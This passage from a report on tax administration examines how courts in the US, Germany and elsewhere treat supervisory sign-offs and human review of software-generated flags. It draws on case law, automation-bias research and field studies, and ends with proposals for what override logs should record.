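The Tax Court at first went further than *Chai* and required a supervisor to approve a penalty before the IRS formally told the taxpayer that it would assert it. Tax Notes' *Penalty Approval Not Required Before Proposed Adjustments Letter* explains that one of four penalties in *Belair Woods* (2020) failed because the IRS could not show approval by then. Several appeals courts have since held that a supervisor who still has the power to refuse may approve later.

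The IRS's December 2024 regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties*, also set late deadlines. If the taxpayer can go to the Tax Court before paying, the supervisor can approve the penalty until the IRS mails the notice of deficiency. In other cases, the supervisor has until the IRS assesses the penalty. *Treasury Finalizes Controversial Regulations on IRS Penalty Oversight but Debate Continues*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as requiring only a last-minute sign-off.

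One of the examples in the regulations seems to support the criticism. An agent sends a taxpayer a report proposing a penalty, and the taxpayer signs it and agrees to pay. The supervisor approves the penalty only afterward, and the approval is still valid. The taxpayer has thus agreed to pay before anyone else considers whether the penalty is justified, which is close to what Congress was worried about. The IRS replies that nobody who commented on the draft rules identified a specific case of bargaining, and that no court has found one. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because taxpayers who settle under a threat seldom end up in court.

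The dispute over timing reached the Supreme Court in 2026. In *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), writing for the government, opposed a request for the Court to decide whether approval must come before the IRS formally proposes the penalty. In *IRS Gets Penalty Approval Wrong, Justices Told*, Farrell (2026) reports that a couple argued the opposite to the justices in April.

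The form of approval matters even less than its timing. Any writing will do, signed or not, if the supervisor meant it as approval. In another of the IRS's examples, it is enough that a supervisor signs a cover memorandum that sends the case to the appeals office and mentions the proposed penalty. The Second Circuit also accepted a rubber stamp in *Deyo* (2008), rejecting a taxpayer's complaint that the supervisor had not signed by hand.

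Neither the statute nor the regulations require the supervisor to have considered the case properly. The IRS explains that a person assigned to review a penalty has the responsibility "to make a judgment call about the appropriateness of the penalty". But it defines approval as assent, and a person can assent without making that judgment. It also cites two Tax Court rulings, *Raifman* (2018) and *Thompson* (2022), in which the judges would not let taxpayers cross-examine the supervisor. The judges thought the answers would be irrelevant because written approval was on the record.

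A supervisor's refusal also carries limited weight. If the supervisor thinks the evidence for a penalty is too thin, an IRS lawyer can still propose that penalty later in the Tax Court with the approval of the lawyer's own superior.

### The $45.6 million worksheet

In October 2025 Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), a large information technology business, asked the Tax Court to look at the quality of a penalty approval. CSC had claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million from a complicated financing transaction. The IRS disallowed the loss, demanded $276.5 million in tax and added a penalty of $45,584,000. CSC conceded that the agent's supervisor, Richard Guastello, had approved the penalty in time. He had signed four documents over two months.

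CSC attacked his reasoning instead. A taxpayer can avoid this penalty if it shows a reasonable basis for its position and disclosed the position properly. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Approval, Reasoned Decision Making, and the Limits of APA Review* describes the worksheet that Guastello signed. At one step, the agent had to record whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms. It had used a different form, so he answered no and, following the instructions, skipped the question about a reasonable basis. CSC argued that Guastello had approved an analysis that left out its defence, and so had not engaged in the reasoned decision-making that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires of federal agencies.

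In *Computer Sciences Corporation*, Judge Lauber ruled for the IRS. The Tax Court had consistently refused to make the IRS prove "the depth or comprehensiveness of the supervisor's review", and it refused again. He also held that the APA's rules on judicial review did not apply, because the approval was only a step toward the notice of deficiency and CSC already had a remedy in the case before the court.

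He added that Guastello would have passed CSC's test anyway. A Treasury regulation accepts disclosure only on the forms named in the worksheet, so the instruction to skip the next question was correct. Guastello had also met CSC's representatives several times and had discussed the form they did use.

The case is a poor example of a rubber stamp because the supervisor knew the dispute well. But the judge's main reason would also protect an approval from someone who knew nothing about it. Review software can work much like CSC's worksheet, taking an official through fixed steps and leaving out whatever the designer thought unnecessary. If the designer had left out a defence that the law allows, the approval would apparently have been just as valid, though CSC could still have raised the defence in court.

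Federal Tax Procedure's blog post *Tax Court Rejects Various Hail Mary Claim, Including APA Claims* (2025) dismisses such arguments as attempts to escape a penalty through a slip in IRS procedure. That is a fair description of the argument made by a company that had discussed its defences with the official it accused of ignoring them.

### A false date

A court that trusts signatures depends on people signing honestly. LakePoint Land II, a partnership, claimed a $38 million tax deduction for giving up development rights over land. The IRS rejected the deduction and imposed penalties that agent Pamela Stafford had proposed and her supervisor, Catherine Brooks, had approved. The ruling in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Vacates Penalty Approval Decision, Will Sanction IRS* (2023) shows what happened to the approval.

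| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2016 | Stafford prepares a sheet listing penalties |
| 10 February 2017 | Brooks signs a longer version, with penalties that IRS lawyers had recommended, and dates it 16 July 2016 |
| 27 March 2017 | The IRS issues its final notice to the partnership |
| 9 August 2022 | Brooks declares to the Tax Court that she signed on 16 July 2016 |
| 2 November 2022 | Brooks tells the IRS's lawyers that the date may be wrong |
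| 19 December 2022 | The lawyers repeat the July date to the court |
| 24 March 2023 | The court accepts the approval and rules for the IRS |
| 10 April 2023 | The court learns that the date is false |

In August 2023 Judge Weiler withdrew the ruling and found that the IRS's lawyers had acted in bad faith. Winston & Strawn's *IRS Backtracks on Penalties and Seeks to Settle Case Involving Backdated Documents* (2023) reports that the IRS became liable for fees and expenses and that the two sides then agreed to settle. The IRS gave up a $15.2 million penalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Backdating Case Nears an End* (2023), and the affair made people wonder about approvals in other cases.

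The true date might have been early enough. Brooks signed more than six weeks before the final notice, and the appeals court responsible for Georgia, where LakePoint had its business, accepts approval at any time before assessment. The IRS made this argument after the true date came to light. By then the judge could not be sure which penalties had appeared on which version of the sheet, so he would not rule for the IRS.

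The evidence against the signed sheet came from the date of a computer file and from emails between Brooks and Stafford; nothing about the sheet itself had made the court suspicious. When the IRS was drafting its 2024 regulations, commenters asked it to require electronic signatures with an automatic time stamp, a request that Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025) connects to LakePoint. The IRS accepted that time stamps might be good practice but declined to require them, because taxpayers could then avoid deserved penalties whenever an employee forgot the stamp. It could have met that concern by requiring stamps but treating a missing one as a reason for closer inquiry, not as grounds for throwing out the penalty.

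American courts have also become less willing to accept a general assurance that somebody checked. Before the IRS seizes property for an unpaid tax debt, the taxpayer can ask for a hearing, at which an appeals officer must verify that the IRS has followed the law. In the *Besicorp* cases, according to the judgment on FindLaw, the officer stated that he had verified compliance with all applicable laws. The taxpayers replied that he had not verified any supervisor's approval of their penalties. In June 2026 the Second Circuit agreed with them. It held that the IRS could not collect the penalties through liens and levies based on that hearing, even though earlier proceedings had settled that the taxpayers were liable, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Absolute Mandate of Section 6330(c)(1) Verification*. The appeals officer has to establish that the supervisor approved the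 penalties, but not that the supervisor thought about them before approving.

### A notice that gave itself away

The Tax Court treats the notice of deficiency similarly. In *Greenberg's Express* (1974), it refused to look behind a notice to see whether the IRS had chosen the taxpayer for audit for discriminatory reasons. In *Estate of Brimm* (1978), it went further and held that both the time officials had spent on a case and any complaint that reviewers had treated their review as a formality were irrelevant. On that view, a taxpayer would gain nothing by proving that the review was a rubber stamp.

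Howard and Ethel Scar found an exception. They had reported tax of $3,269 for 1978 after claiming deductions from a videotape tax shelter. In June 1982 the IRS sent them a notice demanding another $96,600 over a Nevada mining project, though they had never been involved in one. The notice explained that their return was "unavailable at this time", so the IRS had applied the highest tax rate, 70%, to $138,000. It later reduced the demand to $10,374.

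The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held by two judges to one that the notice was invalid. By law, the IRS can send a notice only if it "determines" that there is a deficiency. Judge Fletcher (1987) wrote in *Scar v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that the IRS cannot determine what a taxpayer owes without considering information about that taxpayer. She accepted that courts should keep out of the IRS's internal procedures, but here the judges only had to read the notice.

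Judge Hall, dissenting, thought officials probably had considered the Scars' case. The officials had audited the couple's 1977 return and rejected deductions from the same videotape shelter, and an employee had apparently transposed a code number when preparing the 1978 notice. If she was right, the Scars won even though somebody had considered their case. A taxpayer whose notice contained the correct code would have lost even if no official had looked at the return.

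The Tax Court upheld the notice in *Scar v. Commissioner*, but Judge Sterrett dissented and included a mock notice in his opinion. In it, the IRS mentions a "rumor afoot" that the taxpayer had joined the Amalgamated Hairpin Partnership and regrets that it has been too busy to investigate. He thought this notice would satisfy the majority, which required only an amount and a tax year.

Later judges have kept the exception narrow. Alexi's *What is the effect of a notice of deficiency* quotes a 1993 passage in which the Ninth Circuit limited it to notices that reveal the failure "on [their] face". The TaxProf Blog cites a 2021 appeals ruling for the rule that courts do not generally ask whether the IRS was thoughtful or careless. A few notices still fail. In one later case, summarised in Tax Notes' *Ambiguous Notice of Deficiency Invalid; Tax Court Case Dismissed*, the notice named two different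 taxpayers, and the returns showed that the IRS had made no determination about the one who went to court.

*Scar* is unlikely to help many people flagged by software. A program that inserts the right name and figures and a standard explanation will produce a notice with nothing wrong on its face. The program will also have used information about the particular taxpayer, such as an employer's report. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether a person must consider that information.

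### German officials who ticked the warnings

German tax law sometimes requires judges to examine an official's work more closely. Section 129 of the Fiscal Code lets a tax office correct typing errors, arithmetical errors and similar obvious slips at any time, even when the assessment is otherwise final. The section does not cover errors of judgment or failures to investigate. The Bundesfinanzhof (BFH), Germany's highest tax court, therefore has to decide what kind of mistake the official made.

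The BFH's *Offenbare Unrichtigkeit i.S. des § 129 Satz 1 AO* (VIII R 4/17, 2020) concerned a newly married couple's 2010 tax return. The husband had declared €128,641 from self-employment. The tax office scanned the paper return but missed the page with this income. Its risk management system then produced several warnings. One was that a spouse had earned less than €4,200. Another was that the system could not compare the figures with the previous year's, because the couple had not filed jointly before, and that a person must check the case.

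The official ticked each risk warning. Next to the note about low earnings, she wrote that the husband had self-employment income. In another file, she made a note directly beneath his profit of €128,641. The assessment still left the profit out, and nobody noticed until a colleague worked on the following year's return.

The tax office corrected the assessment in 2014, and a lower court allowed this because it found that the official had formed no new opinion about the income and had only carried the scanning error forward. The BFH disagreed and cancelled the correction. It confirmed that an error can still count as a slip when an official overlooks a warning or handles a case very superficially. But these warnings gave her good reason to doubt the scanned figures, and the court held that she had failed to investigate because she did not compare them with the return. The couple therefore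 kept an assessment that left out most of their income, although they had declared it honestly.

The ticks worked against the tax office because they suggested that the official had seen the warnings, which made it harder to call the omission an accident. In the American penalty cases, a supervisor's mark on the page normally ends the inquiry.

The BFH's line is hard to apply because an overlooked warning may be either a slip or a failure to investigate. It is easier to apply when the carelessness is routine. The BFH's *Berichtigungsmöglichkeit nach § 129 AO bei Abweichen des erklärten Arbeitslohns* (2018) concerned an office that routinely did not compare the wages on paper returns with the figures it had received electronically. The court held that the resulting errors were not obvious slips. FG München's *Urteil v. 15.03.2021* (2021), from the Munich tax court, applies similar reasoning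 to an office that had disregarded the same payments for several years as a matter of routine, and therefore deliberately.

By contrast, the BFH's *Anwendung des § 129 AO bei Abgabe elektronischer Steuererklärungen* (2019) treated an assessment as obviously wrong when a company had left one line of its return blank but the tax office already had documents containing the missing information.

An official may also have to act when the software raises no warning. PwC's *Anwendung von Korrekturnormen bei Veranlagungen unter Verwendung eines Risikomanagementsystems* describes a lower-court case about a taxpayer who had misstated a VAT refund. The official knew the right amount, and the court held that she should have used it even though the risk system had not prompted her to check. The court allowed an appeal because the question was important.

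The married couple had paid too little, so their case does not establish what a court would do for somebody who had paid too much because an official ticked a flag. Section 129 allows corrections in either direction, so the same reasoning could hurt that person. If the official's error was a failure to investigate, the section would not reopen a final assessment. But the duty to investigate is the same, and the Munich reasoning fits a rubber stamp well, because an office that never compares a flag with the return cannot plausibly call the result an oversight.

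### Why a court might prefer not to ask

The German couple's case also supports the American approach. They owed tax on €128,641 and escaped it because of the way an official had been careless. If CSC had won, it would have avoided a $45.6 million penalty because of a worksheet, whether or not it deserved the penalty. A court that looks only for timely approval by the right person avoids most of these windfalls.

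It also gives supervisors a clear rule to follow, and a taxpayer's lawyer can find out fairly quickly whether they followed it. The alternative is to argue about how many files a person can read in a day, as the Indian courts have done, and to have supervisors testify from memory about a form they signed eight years earlier.

Questioning supervisors about their reviews could make those reviews worse. Supervisors who expected to be questioned might stop writing down their doubts, since a candid note that the case was close would become the taxpayer's best evidence. They might also add a standard sentence about careful consideration to every approval. The Tax Court reasons that the taxpayer does not need the supervisor's thoughts, because the court will decide for itself whether the penalty is due.

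These arguments are convincing for a case like CSC's, in which an agent, a supervisor and the company's advisers had discussed the penalty at length. The signature was only a small part of the evidence that someone had considered it. But a reviewer who approves 600 flags in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each, and the file may contain nothing except the flag and the approval. The signature would look the same if the reviewer had spent one second. The American regulations also don't clearly rule out a single approval for a whole list of penalties.

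The presumption of regularity is also less reliable here, because a trained official who can be trusted to do the job may not have enough time to do it. The Dutch tax authority did not know whether a person intervened in some of its selection tools. An authority could justify the presumption by testing its reviewers and publishing how many false flags they caught. A court would learn more from those figures than from cross-examining one reviewer about one flag.

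The promise that a court will decide the matter afresh helps someone with a small bill much less. CSC had reason to litigate because 45 million was at stake. A French pool owner facing €200 a year would probably pay, so the reviewer's check may be the only one the owner gets.

Some American tax penalties have no signature to examine, because the IRS needs no supervisor's approval when software alone calculates the penalty, as Current Federal Tax Developments reported of the *Walquist* case. The 2024 regulations apply this exception even when a taxpayer answers the computer's letter, if the answer only asks for more time. One commenter worried that the IRS could also keep a penalty automatic by ignoring a taxpayer's objection. The IRS replied that its policy is to consider such objections fully. But it added that if it did ignore one, the penalty would need no approval, because there would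 be no employee whose supervisor could give it.

A court can assess a review without either accepting every signature or interrogating the people who sign. The BFH judges cases like the married couple's mainly from the file. It could see what the software had flagged for the official to check and, from the return, what she would have found. A judge could treat a pool flag the same way. Suppose the system had warned that the outline lay closer to the neighbour's house, and the reviewer had approved the flag without looking up the boundary. The judge could call that a failure to investigate without knowing how many seconds the reviewer had spent on it.

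## How reviewers treat machine flags in practice

A court usually has to work out what one official did with one file, whereas researchers can give the same cases to hundreds of people, vary the software's output, and count how often people follow it. In some studies people accept output they should have questioned, and in others they ignore advice that would have helped them. Few of the people studied were tax officials, so applying these results to tax flags requires care.

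### Why a reviewer agrees with the software

Psychologists first noticed automation bias in aircraft cockpits. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the usual definition to a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Mosier and Skitka described people using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. A 2012 review of 74 papers found the effect in many fields and called it "fairly robust".

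The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong output, for example by approving a false flag, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. The German official who knew the right VAT refund but left the return alone because the risk system had not prompted her made an omission error. Reviewing only flagged returns does nothing about omission errors, which is one reason German law requires a random sample.

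Workload is the best-known cause of over-reliance on software, which increases when several tasks compete for people's attention. But David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that it can also occur when someone has a single task, if the software's answer is complicated to check. An official can see at a glance that a blue rectangle is a tarpaulin, but checking a fraud score may mean reading three years of accounts, so a shorter queue would help less with fraud scores. Later work by Lyell and others suggests that too little mental effort is also a risk, so a reviewer who spends all day on easy flags may stop paying attention.

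Rejecting a machine flag often takes more effort than approving it. If a reviewer can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject, approving is the quickest way to clear the queue. A tax authority has good reason to ask why an official dropped a case, since the official might be doing somebody a favour. It could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason for either decision.

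Reviewers also need information beyond the figures the software used, because a reviewer who sees only those figures will probably draw the same conclusion. Guglyuvatyy (2025), in *Balancing innovation and integrity*, reports that the Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in use by May 2024. The office formally keeps people in charge of decisions that go against taxpayers, but has acknowledged that its staff are becoming less able to explain the AI's results.

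But explaining why a tool makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, people at first trusted an automated aid but stopped after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable. If the researchers explained why the aid might err, people relied on it more, including when they should not have. Telling reviewers that the pool detector confuses tarpaulins with pools might therefore make them trust its other findings too much.

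Blame also gives reviewers a reason to approve flags. A reviewer who rejects a correct flag is on record as having let somebody off, which can damage their career. If they approve a false flag, the taxpayer may object and a colleague may correct it, but the taxpayer may also simply pay, and the mistake may never come to light. People seem to check more closely when missing something would have serious consequences, but a mistaken €200 bill is serious mainly for the taxpayer.

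The order of information on the screen could also matter. An authority could have reviewers record their view of a return before they see the score. This would plausibly keep the score from influencing how they read the return, and it would give the authority a separate judgment to compare with the score. The experiments described below did not vary the order, so they cannot show how much this would help.

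Accurate software makes careful review harder. If 2% of flags are false, a reviewer will see an average of 49 correct flags between one false flag and the next, and will have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The French officials checking for pools came across mistakes constantly, which may have kept them alert.

### Clerks who disliked a system but accepted its results

Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, clerks changed the result in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the figure higher, but still below 4%.

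In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But clerks had reasons other than trust to accept the algorithm's results. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked the time to consider a result in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. They also had to give a justification only when they changed a result.

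In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm used unseen workarounds instead of openly correcting it. They could do this because they entered many of the answers themselves. For instance, a person might give a long reply about the main obstacle to finding work, which the clerk had to match to one of 22 options. A different choice could put the person in a different group without being counted as an override. The low override rate therefore understates the clerks' influence.

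A later article on the Polish system, *How context matters* (2025), argues that researchers had focused on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their surroundings. It identifies four kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology. If that is right, a tax authority will achieve little by training reviewers to resist automation bias without also changing their targets and deadlines.

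The Polish evidence is useful on time pressure and fear of supervisors, which tax offices have too. It is a much weaker guide to how many false flags a tax reviewer would miss, because a tax official can often look up the fact behind a flag, while no record could show which group an unemployed person truly belonged in.

### The Dutch childcare benefits files

Reviewers can also work hard and still fail to test a flag. The special team at the Dutch benefits office, for example, received high-risk claims with no reasons attached. The model that selected those claims used nationality as one of its criteria.

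Suppose the model gave a claim a high risk score partly because the parent was not Dutch. A reviewer who knew this could have objected that nationality was no evidence of a false claim. Otherwise, the reviewer could only search the file. A long enough search of most files will turn up a missing signature or a late form, which the reviewer may mistake for what the model detected. The parent could not clear up the suspicion either, because nobody could say what it was.

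Unlike reviewers who approve flags without reading them, these officials spent time on the cases but lacked the knowledge to reject the flags. An authority therefore cannot prove that a review was meaningful just by showing that it was long.

The model was one part of a much larger scandal, in which the office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The surviving records have gaps, so nobody can say how many of those accusations began with the model.

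### Officials who resist the software

The scandal seems to have affected a set of experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in all. Kazim and Tomlinson summarise the experiments, in which participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they saw a written assessment and a numerical prediction of future performance. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the number, and others that a human expert had.

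People in all three experiments were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. The third experiment used civil servants, who were less likely to follow the algorithm. It took place shortly after heavy news coverage of the benefits scandal, and the researchers think this had made officials wary.

These results are weaker evidence against rubber-stamping than they look. The experiments compared trust in software with trust in people, so someone who accepted both without thinking would have shown no automation bias. The Indian superiors who approved dozens of drafts in a day had stopped reading them even though the drafts came from colleagues rather than software.

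In the second experiment, participants were more likely to rely on the score when the lowest-scoring teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name instead of a Dutch one. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow the software when it agrees with what they already believe. Alex Albright found a related pattern among Kentucky judges who received algorithmic bail recommendations. They were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher terms for black defendants than for similar white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and part because individual judges treated black and white defendants differently.

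A tax reviewer who believes that restaurants hide cash might approve every flag on a restaurant and question every flag on a dentist. That reviewer would reject a respectable share of flags overall, but the flags on restaurants would get no real check.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added numbers against the clock and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Then, in the summer of 2023, a group of 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks chose between pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them. Each professional made 12 choices and earned more if the chosen person had performed well.

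About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received grades from software the researchers called fair, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a generic version that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which version they had.

People did not follow either version much. Even when the software's grades clearly favored one candidate, by two points, people chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the software, but its accuracy was probably overstated because it was trained on the same 528 people it graded.

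But the advice still changed the results. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. The fair software removed that preference, while the generic software led people to discriminate against women and Italians. People who had software made more than 11,000 choices, so a small, consistent influence was enough to shift the overall pattern even though most of them felt free to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

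Gaudeul and colleagues describe their results as aversion to algorithms and write that people overrode the fair software to suit their own preferences. Their figures support only part of this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with software as without it, so the fair version neither suppressed personal prejudice nor increased its influence.

The professionals were paid a few euros to guess how well strangers would do at a task, and had no records to check. A tax official checking a mismatch is in a better position. The follow-up interviews may be more relevant to tax offices, though there were only 13 volunteers. Participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A tax reviewer who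 never learns which approved flags were false has the same problem.

### Two tests in Senegal

Two studies did involve tax officials, both with the Senegalese tax administration. They reached opposite conclusions about who does better.

In the first, inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring formula chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the formula than those chosen by inspectors. The formula's audits also detected 47% less evasion and did not reduce corruption. An earlier version of the paper put the gap in detected evasion at 89%. World Bank analysts have since checked the calculations behind the newer figures, according to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer,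 Bachas and colleagues, 2026).

The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* treats the unfinished audits as an implementation problem. The inspectors may instead have had good reason to leave them, since audits of the formula's cases found much less evasion. They may also have worked less hard on cases they had not picked. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning system would have increased detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that the available data were poor and that the inspectors knew things the data did not contain.

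The second study, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), examined property tax in Dakar. It divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. Officials valued the properties in one group using their own judgment, while an algorithm valued those in the other using satellite images and details that officials had recorded on site. The study also tested a version of the algorithm that needed no input from officials, and compared all three methods with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

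The algorithm narrowed the average gap from the professional value by 45% with officials involved and by 56% without them. Officials undervalued expensive homes so heavily that the most expensive fifth faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, when the law implied 8.6%. Bribery does not seem to explain this, because the officials made the same mistake when they valued properties from photographs and had nothing to gain. They also valued the same pictured property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

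Adding people to the algorithm made it worse, because some of them entered the wrong details. The exception was the cheapest fifth of properties, which officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that, if the government wants to protect poorer owners, it should use officials for those properties and the algorithm for all others.

The two studies' results probably differ because of how much the reviewers knew compared with the software. The audit inspectors were experienced, and the software had patchy data. The property officials knew little about prices, while the algorithm had been trained on 4,916 professional valuations. A person is most useful as a check when they have information the software lacks, like the French surveyor who remembers that the blue rectangle is a tarpaulin.

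In the first study, inspectors carried out audits from two lists, and in the second, an algorithm replaced the officials' valuations, so neither tested reviewers who approve or reject individual flags. Together, they still give reason to check which side was right before treating disagreement with software as a good or bad sign. An accurate flag may also achieve little if nobody has time to act on it. The International Growth Centre describes machine-learning software in an Indian state that correctly identified fake suppliers without significantly increasing the tax collected, partly because the audit teams lacked the resources to follow up.

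### Can judicial review reach automation bias?

Kazim, of the legal charity Public Law Project, and Tomlinson, of York Law School, argued in 2023 that British courts do not need a new rule to deal with automation bias, because judges can already find a public decision unlawful on several grounds. At the time, judges had not yet applied those grounds to this problem.

An official must take relevant considerations into account. A reviewer who follows the flag and overlooks the owner's letter explaining that the pool comes down every September may have failed to do so. An official may also rely on something irrelevant by using the software's output for a purpose it was not designed for. Tax authorities could easily do this by treating a score meant for choosing audits as evidence that somebody owes tax.

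Officials also may not fetter their discretion, which means restricting their own choice where the law gives them one. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* (1970), in which a housing minister lost in court because he had treated the agriculture minister's objection to a planning application as decisive. A reviewer who always accepts the computer's answer has arguably done much the same. Officials must also make reasonable inquiries, and a reviewer who relies too heavily on a flag may never learn the relevant facts.

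A claim is easiest to prove when the taxpayer can point to a fact the decision left out. If the owner's letter is in the file and the decision ignores it, the court can rule on that without asking why. Kazim and Tomlinson expect a claim that depends on the bias itself to be much harder to prove. Their example is a system that ranks cases by risk, where every case marked high-risk ends in a decision against the person.

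A judge would then have to decide whether the officials had become too dependent on the ranking. Few officials will admit that they followed it without checking, and the habit may have developed so gradually that they are unaware of it. The best evidence is likely to be data on many decisions, but the government must have collected the data in enough detail, and the claimant must be able to get them. The authority could still reply that the high-risk cases deserved their outcomes. To answer that, the claimant would need to know how many flags were false, which a count of overrides does not show.

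A taxpayer with a good factual argument may therefore do better to leave psychology out of the claim and rely on the file, as the German tax court did in the married couple's case.

### Does a review requirement protect anyone?

Some critics think that requiring human review can make matters worse. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are mostly unable to do what such rules expect of them, so the rules lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency criticized for its software can point to the reviewer, which draws attention away from whether it should use the software at all. Before an agency uses a system, Green would require evidence that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

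Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a policy brief on the EU's then-proposed AI Act. Walter cites an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve a system's incorrect output, and recommends relying on human monitors only in the kinds of cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

An organisation may want a weak review. A researcher who testified to Canadian members of parliament (transcript on openparliament.ca) used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks at the computer's result for three to five seconds. In the researcher's view, organisations do this so that they can call the decision human and avoid the rules on automated decisions. European tax authorities have a similar incentive under Article 22 of the GDPR.

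The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. The same witness mentioned the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, after which it was unclear how much control the pilots had had. In a tax office, managers decide how many false flags to tolerate, how long the queue is and what appears on the screen, but the reviewer's name is on the sign-off when a bad flag becomes a wrongful demand. Holding reviewers responsible for conditions they do not control could backfire, as it seems to have done in Poland, where fear of blame made clerks less willing to change a result.

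The best evidence against the sceptics' view comes from a child-protection hotline in the United States. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, so the researchers could see whether the workers noticed. After the tool was introduced, decisions moved closer to its recommendations overall, but workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong.

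The workers had information about the family besides the score, and they were dealing with possible harm to a child. A tax reviewer with a batch of small flags may have neither the extra information nor the same motivation. The study also doesn't show that the workers caught every error. But both the study and the French figures are hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot supervise software at all. The French figures suggest that officials who had a photograph to check rejected most of the falsely flagged pools.

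Dropping the reviewer would also leave the taxpayer to find the mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) points out that people may not know an automated system is making decisions about them. A taxpayer who does not know about a flag cannot object to it, so at that stage the reviewer is the only person who might catch a mistake.

Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, and a tax authority could partly meet it by copying the hotline study. Whenever it learns of a fault in its software or data, it could check whether reviewers rejected more flags than usual while the fault lasted. The Indian tax department has already compiled some figures of this kind on the false report about Vasuki.

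## Override logs and sign-off records: what they can and cannot show

A tax authority can copy the hotline study only if it has recorded what its reviewers did with each flag. An override log is such a record, listing every flag and what the reviewer did with it, when and why. It therefore includes every override, which is a decision to reject or change what the software proposed. A sign-off shows only that an identifiable official approved something.

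An agency can document its software thoroughly and still have no record of any particular review. In an internal policy from February, the IRS (2026) presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it influences whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of a return the audit covers. Such tools need testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. The IRS must also record which official approved each use of AI, and when. One such entry can cover every return a tool scores for years. It shows who accepted the tool's risks, but not whether anyone reviewed a given taxpayer's return.

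### The entries a log needs

To be useful in a dispute about one taxpayer, a log needs an entry for each flag.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The flag, the reason for it and the software version | Whether reviewers noticed when a version was faulty |
| What was on the screen, and which documents the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer had the means to reject the flag |
| Opening and closing times | The most time the reviewer can have spent |
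| The action: accept, reject, change or ask for more information | The override rate |
| The reason for the action | Whether the reviewer dealt with this taxpayer's facts |
| The reviewer's name, post and powers | Whether the right official decided, and how that official treats other flags |
| Any later correction, including on appeal | Which accepted flags were false |

The log should preserve the screen as the reviewer saw it, or at least list the documents then on file, because files change. An owner's letter may arrive the day after the reviewer accepts a flag. If the log notes only that the reviewer opened the file, nobody could tell a year later that the reviewer decided without the letter.

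The override log should also preserve any label attached to the taxpayer. The Australian Tax Ombudsman's *Bias isn’t always seen* (2026), an investigation of the ATO, warns that the way staff record and frame an issue can influence later decisions, and that a risk framework should not override evidence of how a taxpayer is behaving now. If the log omits the label, the authority can't find out afterwards whether reviewers treated labelled taxpayers differently.

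The later correction is probably the easiest entry to neglect, because it arrives months after the review and often in another department's system. Without it, neither the reviewers nor the people who maintain the software learn which flags were wrong. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes describes a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The report found that the IRS could make more use of examination results in its AI selection models. A high percentage of the examinations selected by its existing models had ended with no change to the tax.

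Corrections on appeal give only a minimum count of false flags, because if an owner pays a mistaken bill without appealing, the flag appears in the log as correct.

### Reasons for accepting a flag

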